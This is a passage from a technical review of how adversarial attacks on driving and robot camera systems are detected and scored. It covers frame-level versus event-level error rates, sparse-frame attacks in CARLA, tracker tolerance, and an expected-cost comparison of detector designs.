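The filter must have achieved this reduction by making it harder for a warning to start, because holding a warning until the score recovers can only add flagged frames. If at most 0.98% of frames are flagged with the filter, then at most 0.98% of scores lie below the lower threshold, and a plain detector using only that threshold would have an FPR at least as low. A stricter threshold normally causes a detector to miss some real hazards or detect them later. Cheng and colleagues report that LSRE caught 99.8% of hazardous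 events, but they do not compare its recall or delay with and without the filter, so the filter's effect on missed and late detections is unknown.

### Attacks on two frames a second

An attacker can also leave most frames alone. Sahu and colleagues attacked two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA, altering every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh (just under two frames a second at 20 frames per second). Both models use camera images and other sensor readings to produce steering, throttle and brake commands, and the attack changed only the camera images.

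The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table shows the scores for blur, ghost objects at the stronger of two settings, and coloured strips at the strongest of three.

| Driving model and attack | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
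|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Transfuser, coloured strips | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 74.2 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interfuser, coloured strips | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Transfuser scored 36 because it collided twice on a route it had completed without collisions when it was not attacked. Sahu and colleagues ran 12 drives with an attack on every eleventh frame, counting the weaker settings, and 11 of them included at least one offence. The two drives without an attack had none.

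The evidence is suggestive but limited, because all the drives used one short route, apparently with one run per setting, and the simulation is partly random. Only blur became steadily more harmful as the attacks became more frequent. Interfuser scored higher in some attacked drives than without an attack, because it normally drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect of ghost objects and strips depends on whether they cover something important in the scene.

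The score also doesn't show what kind of harm occurred. Transfuser scored close to zero both with strips in every frame and with blur in every frame. With strips, it got stuck after about three metres and committed no scored offence. With blur, it covered 65% of the route, had 11 collisions and ran three red lights.

A filter that requires three flagged frames in a row would miss an attack that targets only every eleventh frame, even if the detector caught every attacked frame, unless false flags filled the gaps. The filter could instead raise an alarm when three of the last 23 frames are flagged, the shortest window that includes three attacked frames. But with an FPR of 5% and independent flags, clean driving would meet this condition about 10% of the time. With an FPR of 0.1%, it would do so for about one frame every eight hours. So when attacks are sparse, a filter cannot fully make up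 for a detector's high FPR on single frames.

### When a brief attack does no harm

Some driving systems can tolerate detection errors in a few frames. Many use an object tracker, which follows each car or pedestrian from frame to frame and predicts where it will be next. If the object detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker uses the predicted position instead. It stops tracking the pedestrian only after a set number of frames without a detection.

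Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, built an attack detector on this principle. It compares the objects found in an image with those found in a simplified copy, and it is meant to raise an alarm only if the difference stays large for longer than the tracker's memory. They argue that shorter attacks have little effect on what the vehicle perceives. This is reasonable for attacks that hide an object already being tracked. However, if the alarm comes only when the tracker drops the object, there is no time to respond before the vehicle loses track of it.

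Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, measured the downside of waiting before responding to a possible attack. AdROD protects an object detector from printed patches that keep it from detecting things such as stop signs. In its on-demand mode, a tracker checks for objects that vanish abruptly, since real objects usually shrink or pass behind something first. If the detector doesn't find the object again within a set number of frames, AdROD runs up to ten randomly altered versions of the detector to recover it.

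In an outdoor test, the attack hid or distorted its target in 3.3% of frames when AdROD waited one frame before starting its defence, 5.8% when it waited three, and 7.9% when it waited five. Waiting one frame protected best, but the defence then started almost every time the object detector briefly lost an object for ordinary reasons. Wu and colleagues chose three frames. A false trigger here only uses extra computing time. On the small computer they used, the system processed 68.7 frames per second with the defence off and 13.9 on average under attack. If AdROD had stopped the car instead of running more models, the best waiting time would probably have been longer.

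AdROD's trigger also requires the object detector to have found the object at least once. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, an unprotected detector tracked the stop sign from a distance and lost it only when the car came closer, so this requirement was met. A patch that hid the sign from the start would not set off the trigger.

Whether a brief attack matters seems to depend on three features of the system and the attack:

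- **Memory.** A tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames. In Transfuser, a network turns the camera and LiDAR readings into a planned path, and a controller turns that path directly into steering and braking.
- **The kind of error.** A stop sign is in view for seconds, so one missed frame leaves many chances to see it. A wrong steering or braking command takes effect at once, and later commands start from a worse position.
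- **Timing.** One bad frame during a gap in traffic may do nothing, while the same frame at a junction may cause a collision.

These differences could plausibly explain the contrasting results, but nobody has isolated their effect by running the same attack on one driving system with and without a tracker. A designer can measure how many consecutive bad frames the vehicle tolerates. The filter's delay and the vehicle's response must fit within that time.

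### Counting events instead of frames

Researchers who build other driving monitors have begun to report how many events a monitor catches at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for monitors that predict when a driver will take back control from a driver-assistance system. The same scoring method would work for attack detectors.

Each monitor scores overlapping five-second stretches of driving. A takeover's score is the highest among the stretches that lead up to it, so a single high-scoring stretch is enough to detect it. Wang and colleagues divide the remaining driving into separate three-second blocks and give each block its highest score. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags, for example, one block an hour. An hour has 1,200 blocks, so this is an FPR of about 0.08% per block.

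At one false alarm an hour, the best monitor caught 28% of takeovers. At two an hour, it caught only about 30%. It caught 24% of takeovers at least two seconds ahead and 12% at least three seconds ahead. These results relied on signals that the driver had begun to brake, accelerate or steer. When Wang and colleagues withheld those signals and ended each stretch at least a second before the driver acted, no monitor caught more than about 2% of takeovers.

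The test contained about 16 hours of relevant driving, so the threshold was set using only about 16 false alarms. The method also counts a 30-second false alarm as about ten, because it flags ten blocks. Whether that is fair depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. Ten blocks of braking are worse than one, but a long warning light may be no worse than a short one.

An average over events can still hide poor performance on the most serious ones. In a separate breakdown, one takeover model caught 79% of the takeovers in which only the steering assistance switched off, but 30% of those in which steering and speed control switched off together, which Wang and colleagues consider the most relevant to safety. An attack detector could similarly catch widespread noise easily but miss the removal of a single pedestrian.

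Event scoring can also reward early warnings that frame scoring counts as false alarms. LSRE warned of hazards an average of 2.5 seconds before they began. In clips with an approaching emergency vehicle, its published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 25% of the frames labelled safe, three times the share in normal driving. Some of those flags were probably early warnings. But a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every clip would also have caught every event long before it began, so the event score means little without the false alarm rate in ordinary driving. For an attack detector, the counterpart of lead time is the delay between the first attacked frame and the alarm.

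### Braking on an alarm

The most direct test is to let the vehicle respond to its alarms and count the collisions. Xiong and colleagues did this with RiskMonitor, a collision-risk monitor that is not an attack detector either. In simulated dangerous encounters with stationary, crossing and oncoming vehicles, the driving model UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs. When the car braked to a stop in response to RiskMonitor's alarms, the rate fell to 23.7%.

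UniAD's own collision avoidance was active in both cases, so the improvement was in addition to its effect. A simpler version of RiskMonitor, which does not use the positions of other vehicles relative to the planned path, reduced the rate to 26.5%.

These scenarios favour a monitor that brakes readily, because about half of the samples were positive and a car loses little by braking unnecessarily in a scene designed to end in a crash. At a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 95% of the alarms were correct, which implies an FPR of about 2.7% given that share of positives. In ordinary driving, with two samples a second, the same FPR would produce roughly 190 false flags an hour. In nuScenes, which consists of ordinary driving, collisions were much rarer, and precision fell to between 46.5% and 63.1% when half of them were caught, depending on the driving model.

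The fall in collisions is therefore good evidence that the alarms come early enough to be useful, but it doesn't show that a car could use the same threshold on a normal journey.

### A robot that can live with a 25% false positive rate

*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) tested how good an attack detector must be before it helps. The robot in the study finds its position by comparing its current camera image with stored images of known places. An attack replaces part of the image's data, for instance with values from a stored image of somewhere else, so that the robot mistakes its position.

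Malone and colleagues simulated the detectors instead of building them. For each image, the simulated detector raised an alarm at random, with a probability equal to its set TPR if the image was attacked and its set FPR if it was clean. The five detectors ranged from a TPR and FPR of 50% each, which is equivalent to guessing, to a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%.

The robot has two speeds, and its route is divided into zones. In each zone, the chance of attack per image is 10% at one speed and 70% at the other. The robot does not know which speed is safer or where a zone ends. It can reject position estimates from flagged images, and it counts its alarms. When the count passes a limit, the robot tries each speed for a while and continues at the one with fewer alarms. Malone and colleagues repeated this on two recorded routes, one in an office and one on a campus, with 100 random zone layouts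 for each.

A detector with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25% was enough to cut the mean error in the robot's position along the route by about half, because the robot could identify the safe speed by counting alarms over many images. If a share a of the images is attacked, the detector flags a share equal to a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR. That is 30% at the safe speed, where 10% of images are attacked, and 60% at the other speed, where 70% are. Over 20 images at each speed, the robot would count about 6 alarms at the safe speed and 12 at the other, and it would pick the safe speed more than 95% of the time. A robot that kept to one speed would face attacks on about 40% of its images on average, compared with 10% for one that always chose correctly.

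The gap between the two shares is 0.6 × (TPR − FPR), so the choice of speed depends mainly on the difference between the two rates. A detector with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1% produces almost the same gap as the first detector. But a car that responded to every flagged frame would respond to 18,000 clean frames an hour with the first detector and 72 with the second.

The robot can tolerate the high FPR because attacks are common and false alarms do little harm. Even at an FPR of 25%, a quarter of the alarms are real at the safe speed and seven eighths at the other speed. If one image in a million carried an attack, only about one alarm in 333,000 would be real. After a false alarm, the robot typically discards one position estimate and sometimes tries the other speed unnecessarily, which is far less harmful than needless braking in traffic.

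The simulated detectors' errors may also harm the robot less than a real detector's would. Because each simulated decision is an independent draw, errors average out over a few images. A real detector that raised false alarms in one corridor would do so at both speeds, and one that could not recognise a certain type of attack would miss it every time. A TPR of 75% could then mean that the detector reliably catches three types of attack and always misses the fourth.

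### From error rates to harm

The frame-level expected-cost rule can be rewritten for whole attacks. For each type of attack, let A be the number of attacks per hour, H the harm that one does without a detector, R the share that raise an alarm, and S the share of the harm that the response then prevents. Let F be the number of false alarms per hour and C the cost of each. The expected cost per hour is

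F × C + the sum over all types of attack of A × H × (1 − R × S).

The FPR affects this cost only through F, and the TPR affects it only through R. The filter changes both F and R, and its delay reduces S because a later alarm prevents less harm. The response determines C and also affects S.

The numbers in this example are invented. A vehicle faces one sustained attack and one sparse attack in 1,000 hours. A false alarm costs $10. Without a filter, the detector raises ten false alarms an hour, catches both attacks and prevents 95% of the harm. With a filter, it raises one false alarm an hour, catches only the sustained attack and prevents 90% of the harm from it. The table shows the expected cost per 1,000 hours if a sustained attack does $100,000 of harm.

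| Design | A sparse attack also does $100,000 of harm | A sparse attack does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Detector without a filter | $110,000 | $105,000 |
| Detector with a filter | $120,000 | $20,000 |

With the detector's per-frame TPR and FPR unchanged, the better design depends on how the driving system uses the frames. If it acts on every frame, the design without a filter is slightly better. If a tracker fills in for the few attacked frames, the design with a filter is far better, and using the detector without a filter is worse than having no detector.

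A tester can measure most of these quantities in a simulator by running each drive four times, with and without the attack and with and without the detector connected to the controls. The attacked drives show how much harm the alarms prevent, and the clean drives show how much harm false alarms cause. The tester cannot use the simulator to measure A, the number of attacks that a vehicle will meet on real roads.
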